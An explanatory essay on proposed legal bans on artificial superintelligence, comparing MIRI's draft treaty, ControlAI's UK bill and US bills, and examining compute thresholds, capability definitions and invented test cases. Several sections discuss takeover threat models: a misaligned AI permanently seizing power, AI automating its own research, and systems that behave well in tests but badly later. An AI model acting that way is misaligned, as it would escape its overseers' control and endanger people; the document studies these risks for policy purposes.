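# What a ban on superintelligence would prohibit: capability definitions, compute limits and research restrictions

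## The proposed bans and the questions each must answer

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would be much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies are openly working towards it, and since late 2025 campaigners and legislators have responded with proposals to outlaw this work: an open statement, a draft agreement between states, a bill in the British Parliament and a pair of bills in the US Congress. Supporters of these proposals fear that people would permanently lose control of such a system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, predicts in its *Summary* of the draft agreement that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe.

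Superintelligence does not exist yet, so the drafters of a ban cannot point to an example, as legislators outlawing landmines can. They have to describe in advance, in words that a court or an inspector can apply, what developers may not build and which steps towards it they may not take.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level on nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence performs far above that level, but the difference is one of degree, and nobody has defined the point where AGI ends. The distinction is harder to apply to current systems because their abilities are uneven. A system may outperform specialists at mathematics and still fail at an errand that a junior office worker could manage.

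Developers produce such a system, called a model, by training it. Computers run an enormous number of small calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on the data or tasks its developers have chosen. Training compute is the total number of those calculations, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is roughly a single addition or multiplication. People write these large totals as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros and 10^25 is ten times as much. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4.

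Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given ability. It improves every year as researchers find better training methods, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model than it used to. A law with a compute threshold applies a rule only above a set amount of training compute. As efficiency improves, models on both sides of that threshold become more capable, even though the threshold stays the same.

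### The proposals and where they stand

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement was one sentence long and included no draft legal text.

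MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft the following month. Its fifteen articles set out an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. Article I bars the parties from developing or deploying superintelligence. Later articles put this ban into practice by limiting training compute, requiring all but small clusters of AI chips to be moved into monitored facilities, and restricting research that would make powerful models cheaper to train. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt this text right away. Its staff outline a slower route in which the two countries first track their own chips, then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate verifiable limits.

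The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British draft bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI released the draft on 7 September 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20.

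He did not back it. The government's stated reason, as Stan gave it, is only that the bill is not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, added that the government was still open to narrower measures against national security risks. Other ministerial statements partly explain its position. Lord Wood of Anfield, in an answer of 28 September published as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described a policy in which existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use. His answer concerned international regulation and did not mention Sobel's bill, but the policy is hard to reconcile with a ban on development. Regulators at the point of use act only after a system exists, which the ban's supporters think is too late. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament the day before the bill's introduction that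 Britain should develop and deploy the most advanced AI as well as benefit from it, in Narayan (2026), *Artificial intelligence update*.

Ministers have not dismissed the danger. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra spoke of "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and ASI and said the government must take the possibility seriously. The tone was much more urgent a year later. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that Burnham warned a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI was approaching the point where systems could build themselves without human control. He proposed an international compact that falls some way short of banning a class of system. Its four guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit.

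The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November, but the debate probably did not take place. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called a separate debate on 19 November, led by a Plaid Cymru MP, the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI systems. That would be odd if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. It also would not be unusual for the bill to miss its slot, because it is a private member's bill, one without government sponsorship. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says such bills rarely become law because parliamentary time is limited.

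US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and separately pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department has rules and model reviews in place. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered models, or deploy any they had not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

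The November midterm elections changed the bills' prospects. Democrats won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, called for the ban to be at the top of the party's agenda on its first day in control. But both bills were still in committee after the vote, as Landes noted in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. They will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. They would also compete with other bills. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI in early December, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Such a regulator judges models one at a time, so Congress would not need to define superintelligence.

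### What a prohibition has to specify

The penalties in these bills are heavy, and that raises the standard the drafting has to meet. Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* an individual who develops superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the destruction of the model. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. People who face such sentences are entitled to know beforehand what the law forbids. (ControlAI's text is a fair guide to the bill that Sobel introduced, although the two may differ in places. The definition of superintelligence quoted after the introduction in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* matches the draft almost word for word.)

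A drafter must first decide whether to ban a thing or a kind of conduct. A ban on the finished system alone would be broken only once the danger already existed, so all three texts also restrict earlier steps. The British draft restricts what it calls precursors, which are the inputs, abilities and lines of research that bring superintelligence closer, with varying severity. Suppliers of computing power would have to keep registers of their customers. Developers would have to take precautions against improving certain skills in their models, such as hacking and manipulating people, and anyone who set out to improve those skills materially would be committing the main offence, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. Automating AI research would be a crime in itself with the same maximum penalty. MIRI's agreement restricts earlier steps through its limits on training and research,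 and the American bill does so through its pause.

A ban must also specify what state of mind makes a developer liable, because developers often do not know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A law that punished only intentional development would miss a company that aimed at a better programming assistant and got something far more powerful, while a law that ignored intention would criminalize anyone whose model turned out to be unexpectedly powerful. ControlAI's proposal falls between the two and covers both intention and "reckless disregard". A person is reckless if there was a substantial risk that their work could lead to superintelligence and they either failed to consider it properly or went ahead where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped. The Standard reports that recklessness is also the test for some of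 the American penalties.

Under the British version, a court would presume a substantial risk wherever the person's work had materially improved one of the listed skills, which include hacking. This presumption could matter more than the test itself. Narayan told Parliament that, according to the government's AI Security Institute, the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. On that trend, nearly every new leading model would trigger the presumption. The prosecution would still have to prove that the developer had behaved unreasonably, but it would start with an advantage in arguing that a substantial risk existed.

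Outsiders must also be able to detect a breach. The British definition depends roughly on whether a system can overpower a government, which nobody can safely test. Drafters therefore look for a measurable proxy for the danger. Training compute is the most popular one because a developer can estimate it before training starts. MIRI's proposal relies on it heavily and would require anyone planning a training run above a fairly low level of compute to report their code, data and expected FLOP to an international technical body. The American House bill uses compute to decide which models the pause covers, while its permanent ban depends on what a system can do. Under the British draft, an expert in evaluating AI judges whether an improvement in a skill is "material". Ministers could prescribe tests, but the results would count only as evidence.

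ControlAI's proposal allows almost no exceptions. Someone charged with intentionally developing superintelligence could not plead that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code or was a sideline of other research. The prohibition binds the Crown, so it would cover government laboratories as well as private ones, and there is no general exemption for safety research. An individual does have a defence, but must show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. MIRI's proposal is more permissive. Its technical body could authorise specialised training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes, and the agreement expressly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

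Finally, someone must be able to update the terms, because a list of dangerous skills or a compute figure will go out of date. Under the British draft, the Home Secretary could add skills and lines of research to the lists with Parliament's approval, but only new legislation could change the Act's definition of superintelligence. Under the American House bill, the head of the new department would adjust the compute figure every year. Under MIRI's proposal, the technical body would make most updates, but either the United States or China could veto them.

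### Five test cases

The problems with definitions of this kind tend to appear only when somebody applies them. Each of the five invented cases below tests a different part of a prohibition.

| Case | What it is | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The large frontier model | A general model, able across the whole range of cognitive work | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The small efficient model | A general model with the same abilities as the large one | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
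| The narrow specialist | A model that is superhuman at protein design and at nothing else | 10^25 FLOP |
| The research agents | Thousands of copies of an existing model doing AI research, with humans approving each stage | None for the copies, since the model already exists |
| The efficiency paper | A published method that cuts the compute needed for training tenfold | None of its own |

Most people who call for a ban have the large frontier model in mind. A big company trains it in a big data centre, and the project is hard to hide because it needs so many chips for so long. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might sustain 40% of that in training. At that rate, the training run would occupy roughly 100,000 chips for nearly five months. It is hard to see what a definition would cover if it did not cover this model. Even so, a ban might not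 cover it, because a model can be general and very able without being superintelligent, and each definition puts that boundary in a different place.

The small efficient model can do everything the large one can, so it is exactly as dangerous, but it needed a thousandth of the compute. On the same assumptions, 1,000 chips would train it in about two weeks, which is feasible for a great many companies and some universities. Any rule based only on abilities has to treat the two models alike, though a rule based only on compute may well treat them differently.

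The narrow specialist poses the opposite difficulty. It designs proteins better than any human expert but can't write a letter or plan a journey. Drug developers want tools like this. The model could also design harmful proteins, but that is a different danger from the one these bans address. Its training compute exactly equals the figure in the US House bill.

In the research agents case, a company runs thousands of copies of a model it already has and sets them to work designing better AI. Its staff approve each stage before the next begins. No single copy is superintelligent, and the danger comes from the number of copies and what they might produce. The case includes staff approval because ControlAI's definition of automated AI research depends on whether a person has approved the work in advance. It doesn't specify how closely the staff read what they approve.

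The efficiency paper describes a method that lets anyone train a model of a given ability with a tenth of the compute. The researcher who published it may have been trying to save electricity. Her method would cut the compute needed to train the large frontier model from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^25, and two more discoveries of the same size would cut it to the amount used for the small efficient model. Because she has built no AI system that an inspector could find in a data centre, a law can apply to her only if it restricts what she studies or publishes.

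## Why fear of a takeover makes the ban hard to define

These proposals extend as far back as chips, skills and research papers because their drafters fear that a single sufficiently capable AI system could permanently take power from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. This takeover premise combines four claims: nobody could recall such a system once it existed, nobody can say in advance which training run or method will produce it, the step from a safe system to a dangerous one may be short, and someone with modest resources might take that step. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, and each one changes what a legal definition has to do.

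### A system that nobody can recall

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which presents MIRI's draft agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues separate takeover from dangers that humanity would probably survive, such as mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and even war. They think takeover would plausibly end in extinction, either because the system acted to stop people from building rivals or as a side effect of its pursuit of some unrelated goal. Developers cannot rule this out by design, because nobody knows how to adjust a model's internal numbers by hand to give it a chosen goal.

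If that is right, the law has to apply before the system exists. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez points out that a rule against whatever causes extinction would take effect only after extinction, when nobody could enforce it. Hernandez also wants strict liability, which would make developers liable for taking a prohibited step regardless of their intent. ControlAI's bill would instead require prosecutors to prove at least recklessness.

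Acting this early makes clear drafting harder. Legislators can usually leave some words vague because courts settle the meaning over years of cases, and society survives the occasional wrong acquittal. Courts could not refine a ban on superintelligence this way if the first serious violation might lead to a takeover. Hernandez therefore wants exact thresholds from the start and cites the quantities used in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kg of plutonium. But physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and nobody has an equivalent figure for AI.

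In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the fear of an irreversible takeover. They expect AI to spread slowly and remain under human control. They think that the danger comes mainly from putting AI to use, and that organisations don't hand important decisions to a system until it has done well at minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. They accept that a system might behave well in tests and badly later, but regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on, partly by using AI.

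The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the least cautious users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they did so largely without their institutions' involvement. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has not given it control, so the figure is weak evidence about takeover, but it does show people skipping the institutional checks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Scher and colleagues add that some AI-assisted attacks may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against, and that defences that would eventually work may come too late.

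A drafter who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor here can regulate use rather than development. A company could train a large frontier model, a regulator could withdraw it if it caused harm, and the legal definition could improve with each case. This is close to the policy Lord Wood described to Parliament.

### No way to know which system it will be

Scher and colleagues say that the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, so they conclude that the limits should be conservative. Their proposed agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute they estimate was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 has not led to a takeover, and people could keep using it, but nobody could train another model on that scale. They argue that gains in algorithmic efficiency would make a new model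 of that scale more capable than the old one.

Until someone knows where the danger begins, a drafter can't write a rule that is both clear and narrow. A compute limit is clear, but it must be set low to allow for that uncertainty, so it covers many harmless models. A rule that describes the danger itself covers fewer systems, but no court could tell whether a model would fit the description before it was trained. Drafters also don't know which method would produce superintelligence. Nearly all current AI comes from deep learning, the training of large networks of adjustable numbers, but Scher and colleagues would extend their research restrictions to other approaches if those seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

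Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay implies that any preparation made today for superintelligence will turn out to be aimed at the wrong thing. Scher and colleagues reply that waiting would make any later agreement harder to check, because chips will spread and governments may build secret facilities.

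Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there is a distinct thing to ban. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", because intelligence has no single scale on which a system could rank far above people. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have always gained power by using tools, including AI. The AI Futures Project responds with a 2017 paper's joke argument, which used the same reasoning to show that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a long, thin snake is neither clearly larger nor clearly smaller than a person, but a jumbo jet is larger by any measure.

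The joke is a good defence of the concept, but it doesn't help a drafter much. The law would have to stop developers well before they built the equivalent of a jumbo jet, so every case that reached a court would be a borderline one, like the snake. ControlAI's definition partly avoids the dispute over intelligence because it depends on a system's power over human authorities, but courts would still have to decide borderline cases about power.

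If evaluators could recognise a dangerous system in advance, the ban would be much easier to define. The law could name the features that make a system dangerous and permit everything else, or it could leave the decision to a licensing body like those proposed in Congress.

### How much warning there would be

Scher and colleagues do not expect the years of clear warning that would let drafters write a modest law now and tighten it later. One reason is that a single discovery can bring a lot of progress at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. They also fear that AI systems able to do AI research would speed up their own development and go far beyond human level within months or a few years.

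The legal limit therefore has to be set well below the dangerous level of capability, with enough margin for the largest plausible jump. In practice, a ban on superintelligence would also forbid some systems that are only about as capable as people. Scher and colleagues, for example, are mainly concerned about superintelligence, but they want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

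Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more powerful a takeoff, and they have argued about its speed for years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, expects AI that is "merely very powerful" to arrive first, probably years before anything "incredibly powerful". He defended this view in 2021 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, in a debate recorded in *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*. Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt transition, like a phase change. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, if Christiano is right, people will be able to test systems slightly below human level, win governments' support and correct some of their mistakes, though companies and states will be competing in a disorderly way with nobody in charge.

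Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's part in AI research to grow gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees, and forecasts no sudden break, but argues that smooth growth can still be too fast to manage. For example, at the five-month doubling that Narayan reported for cyber tasks, the tasks would become about 28 times longer in the two years that a new law might easily take. A drafter therefore needs to compare the likely warning time with the time it takes to amend the law.

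Scher and colleagues, citing Yudkowsky, also argue that the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Regulators might then draw the wrong lessons from years of experience with weaker systems.

If drafters did not fear that a permitted system might be only a short step from a dangerous one, they could set the limit closer to the danger. The French AI safety centre CeSIA thinks continuous progress would make it easier to regulate in time, though not necessarily easy. Drafters could also worry less about a single decisive event. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that the case for planning around one critical deployment depends on how likely a large jump is. The list of precursors could start short, and ministers could add to it as evidence came in.

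### Whether there is a cheap route

Scher and colleagues fear that better training methods will eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, or that some approach other than deep learning will need far less compute from the start. Their agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed for the test cases, 16 chips would take about two and a half years to train the small efficient model, or about three months with the method in the efficiency paper. The developer would still need official approval for the run, but inspectors would not be monitoring the chips.

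Closing that route means regulating small collections of chips and then the published ideas that make them more useful. The ban is widest here because it reaches people who have built nothing dangerous and may never intend to. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and defend it only as a necessity.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the cost of building capable AI is falling and that the know-how is already widespread. They conclude that governments should not attempt a ban, because enforcing it would require ever harsher measures. They add that restrictions would leave a few companies supplying everyone, so one flaw could affect thousands of products at once. They prefer resilience, by which they mean strengthening likely targets and improving society's ability to absorb harm. Scher and colleagues answer that enforcement is still practical today,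 because the chips are expensive and specialised, the supply chain is concentrated, and probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the relevant research. This is an argument for acting soon, since it weakens as costs fall. Resilience, however, only helps with failures that leave someone able to recover.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, takes a position between them in an essay on restraining AI development. He thinks a large coalition of countries could use limits on compute to prevent a catastrophic system for at least a few years. He is much less sure about algorithms, and he finds the surveillance needed to rule out every secret project frightening in itself.

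If only huge projects could produce superintelligence, the law could apply solely to the large frontier model and the few developers able to build it, and the efficiency paper could be published without permission.

### Banning too much or too little

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers harmless systems and under-inclusive if it misses dangerous ones. Drafters who accept the takeover premise will tolerate a great deal of over-inclusion, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows why.

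Suppose developers plan 1,000 systems, one of which would lead to a takeover. Society loses 1 unit of benefit for each harmless system the law bans. A narrow rule bans 10 harmless systems and has a 20% chance of missing the dangerous one, while a broad rule bans 300 and has a 2% chance. A miss causes a loss of 1,000,000 units if nobody can undo it, but only 500 if people can shut the system down and repair the damage. The expected loss from a miss is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause.

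| Invented example | Harmless systems banned | Chance of a miss | Total expected cost if irreversible | Total expected cost if recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | 10 | 20% | 10 + 200,000 = 200,010 | 10 + 100 = 110 |
| Broad rule | 300 | 2% | 300 + 20,000 = 20,300 | 300 + 10 = 310 |

The broad rule's expected loss is about a tenth of the narrow rule's if failure is irreversible, and nearly three times as large if failure is recoverable. The broad rule bans 290 more harmless systems but cuts the chance of a miss by 18 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if a miss would cause a loss of more than about 1,600 units. The table also makes the broad rule look better than it should in the recoverable case, because it leaves out regulators' ability to learn from a miss and improve the narrow rule.

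Narayanan and Kapoor object to making policy this way. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but there are no past takeovers to count and no precise model to calculate from. Estimates of the risk are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far less likely accidents. They can cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey shows that the fear is common among experts, but it is a much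 weaker basis for estimating risk than the tested components and operating records that engineers can use for a reactor.

Carlsmith accepts calculations of this sort but adds the harm from delay. Safe superintelligence might protect humanity from other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from such causes at roughly 0.1% a year. If such a catastrophe also counts as a loss of 1,000,000 units in the invented example, and only the broad rule delays safe superintelligence, each year of delay adds an expected loss of 1,000 units. The broad rule's advantage of about 180,000 units would then justify a delay of up to 180 years. But if there is only a 1% chance that any of the planned systems is dangerous, the advantage shrinks to about 1,500 units, which would justify only 18 months.

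This is why Carlsmith criticises advocates who would keep restrictions in place for a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast safety research is reducing it. By his rough figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that reduction should be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

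A broad rule may also fail to catch the right things. One commenter on Hernandez's essay recommends starting with a definition that is too broad and narrowing it as knowledge improves. Another cites the American assault-weapons ban as a warning, saying it picked out rifles largely by their military look and left more powerful hunting rifles on sale. A compute limit of 10^24 FLOP on its own would make a similar mistake with the test cases by forbidding the narrow specialist and allowing the small efficient model.

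### A ban in stages

Carlsmith proposes to "build the brakes", so that governments can stop AI development if the evidence justifies it. He doubts that a total stop could last for decades. He would have developers move forward in stages and show at each stage that the next would be safe enough. The standards could change if, for example, secret projects were catching up. Within one country, an independent regulator could judge the evidence, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any. Independent review would be harder between rival countries, because the United States would not want to show its technical secrets to an inspector who might pass them to China.

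With this approach, a drafter sets a series of limits, each just beyond the systems people have already been able to study, instead of a single distant limit at superintelligence. The definition can then be less ambitious, but someone has to decide what counts as adequate evidence of safety.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, don't believe researchers could supply that evidence. As Carlsmith describes their position, they think humans today aren't intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem, and they would use a long halt to enhance human intelligence first. A law based on that view would need no procedure for approving the next stage. Carlsmith considers such a law less likely to win support, and he sees safety research on real AI systems as the main reason to delay. But his plan depends on the stages being small. If progress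 comes in the sudden jumps that Yudkowsky expects, a developer with permission for one stage could reach dangerous capabilities before applying for the next.

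## Defining superintelligence by comparison with human performance

People usually explain superintelligence by comparing it with humans. A legislator who defines it this way needs no theory of intelligence and can expect voters to understand the definition. To apply it, a court would need to know which humans the law means, which tasks count, and by how much the AI must outperform those humans. Existing definitions differ on these points or leave them unspecified.

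### The definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularise the term "superintelligence". In a 1998 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he applied the term to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The earlier definition is stricter because the comparison is with the best human brains, while the later one leaves the comparison group undefined. This vagueness did little harm because Bostrom was marking out a subject for discussion.

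MIRI's definition is stricter about breadth. In the introduction to their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Read literally, that would exclude a system far ahead of people at every task but one. Article II of the agreement instead requires performance so far above human level that the AI could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is mainly a test of power.

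U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, is a September 2025 bill by two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It defines an AI as superintelligent only if the AI has all three of the following traits, or if someone could easily modify it to have them. The AI can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals in open-ended settings, can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and has the potential to change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly" get around human control.

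S. 2938 would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy rather than ban superintelligence. Developers above a certain level of training compute would have to take part. The programme would help Congress judge whether superintelligence was likely to arise, and would draw up options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. A loose definition is tolerable for that purpose because no one could be imprisoned on the basis of it.

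Sanders and Casar published a summary of their bill a year later, on 3 September 2026. Its definition covers any system that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The wording is so close to that of S. 2938 that the drafters probably borrowed it. But they left out the conditions about autonomy and self-modification, which made the definition much wider, and they attached a prison sentence of up to 20 years. The bill also covers AI that is able to disempower humanity, but either criterion is enough, so a system that met the human comparison would be illegal even if it couldn't threaten anyone.

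### From "match" to "exceed"

The sponsors had changed the wording by the time they introduced the bill. Their press release of 23 September, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also used "exceeds". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) paraphrases the bill as referring to a system that beats human performance in most domains "or tasks", an addition that could matter in court.

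| Definition | Required level | Breadth | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's book, 2014 | "Greatly exceeds" humans | "Virtually all domains of interest" | None |
| MIRI's introduction, 2025 | "Substantially smarter" than humans | "All cognitive tasks" | None |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | "Match or exceed" | "Most domains or tasks" | Long autonomous operation and possible self-modification |
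| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | "Match or exceed" | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | None |
| Sanders and Casar's press release, 23 September 2026 | "Exceeds" | "Most domains" | None |

The wording of 3 September would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence, because it covered AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what most people mean by AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the summary's definition of illegal superintelligence covered GPT-6 Astra.

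Changing "match" to "exceed" may not make AGI legal. Because AI abilities are uneven, a system will probably surpass people at its best subjects long before it catches up with them at its worst. By the time it reaches human level on nearly every task, as AGI requires, it will probably be ahead on most of them, perhaps only slightly. It would then exceed human performance across most domains, so the new wording would ban it too. The only AGI still allowed would be one with unusually even abilities, which matched people on nearly every task but exceeded them on very few. Drafters who wanted to permit AGI would need to add a word like Bostrom's "greatly" before "exceed".

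Changing "a broad range" to "most" could matter more. A system that equalled people in 20 very different subjects out of 100 would arguably have a broad range of abilities, but it would need to equal them in at least 51 to do so in most.

People who accept the takeover premise may prefer the earlier wording, because a ban on matching humans would provide some safety margin. But if Congress wants to ban AGI, it should use that term. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and developers should not have to guess how a judge will read "match" to know whether they are liable.

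A court could not rely on the everyday meaning of "superintelligence" either. President Trump said in September 2026 that US government documwould replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams commented that he seemed unaware that the word already had a specific meaning. If officials follow his instruction, government documents will use "super intelligence" for all AI, including spam filters, as well as for the systems Sanders wants to outlaw.

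### Which humans, which tasks and how much better

None of the definitions in the table specifies which humans the AI has to beat. A typical adult cannot translate Hungarian, prove a theorem or read an X-ray. A model that did all of these fairly well would exceed that adult at most specialised work, and today's chatbots may already do so. Beating the best specialist in each field would be far harder, and outdoing whole organisations harder still. An AI might be better than every engineer at an aircraft manufacturer and still be unable to do what thousands of them do together. AI could reach the legal threshold years earlier under one of these readings than under another.

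The law would also need to specify which tools the humans may use. An accountant does better with a spreadsheet than with a pencil, and may do better still with an AI assistant. If the comparison allows AI assistance, the human standard rises each time a better assistant comes out, and a new model might never exceed it by much. If it excludes AI assistance, the standard stays roughly the same, but fewer and fewer people work without AI.

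The choice of tasks matters just as much. Suppose an official test has 100 tasks in ten domains, and 60 are in mathematics, programming and writing because those are easy to mark. An AI that beats people at those 60 tasks and nothing else is ahead on most tasks but in only three of the ten domains. If the law covers "most domains or tasks", a prosecutor could count tasks while a defendant counts domains. S. 2938 requires the comparison to include decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour, but each could be tested in hundreds of ways.

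"Exceeds" also sets no minimum margin, so a lead of 1% would be enough. It is unclear how to weigh quality against speed, for example if a model drafts a slightly worse contract than a good solicitor would but finishes in a minute. Bostrom's book includes "speed superintelligence", a system that can do everything a human mind can do but much faster. The bills refer only to "performance and capabilities", which a court could interpret as including speed or not.

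Without the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", a developer could evade the ban by disabling one or two abilities before an inspection and restoring them afterwards, or by selling a weakened model that customers knew how to repair. But the law would have to specify for whom the change must be easy, since a company with its own data centre can retrain a model in ways that a hobbyist can't. The phrase could also cover many existing models if brief extra training or access to better tools would bring them within the definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Within the human comparison, that objection is strongest against this phrase and against "match". The press release of 23 September mentions neither, although a press release needn't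 give the full definition.

### Attempts to measure the comparison

Researchers have tried to make the comparison more exact, mostly to track progress towards AGI. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI by the share of people it outperforms. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The next three levels begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a system at the top level, "superhuman", outperforms everyone. For each task, AI is compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English writing is judged against that of adults who are fluent and literate in English.

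The scheme grades breadth separately. A narrow system performs well on a limited set of tasks, while a general one performs well on a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging. They reserved the term artificial superintelligence for a system that is both general and superhuman.

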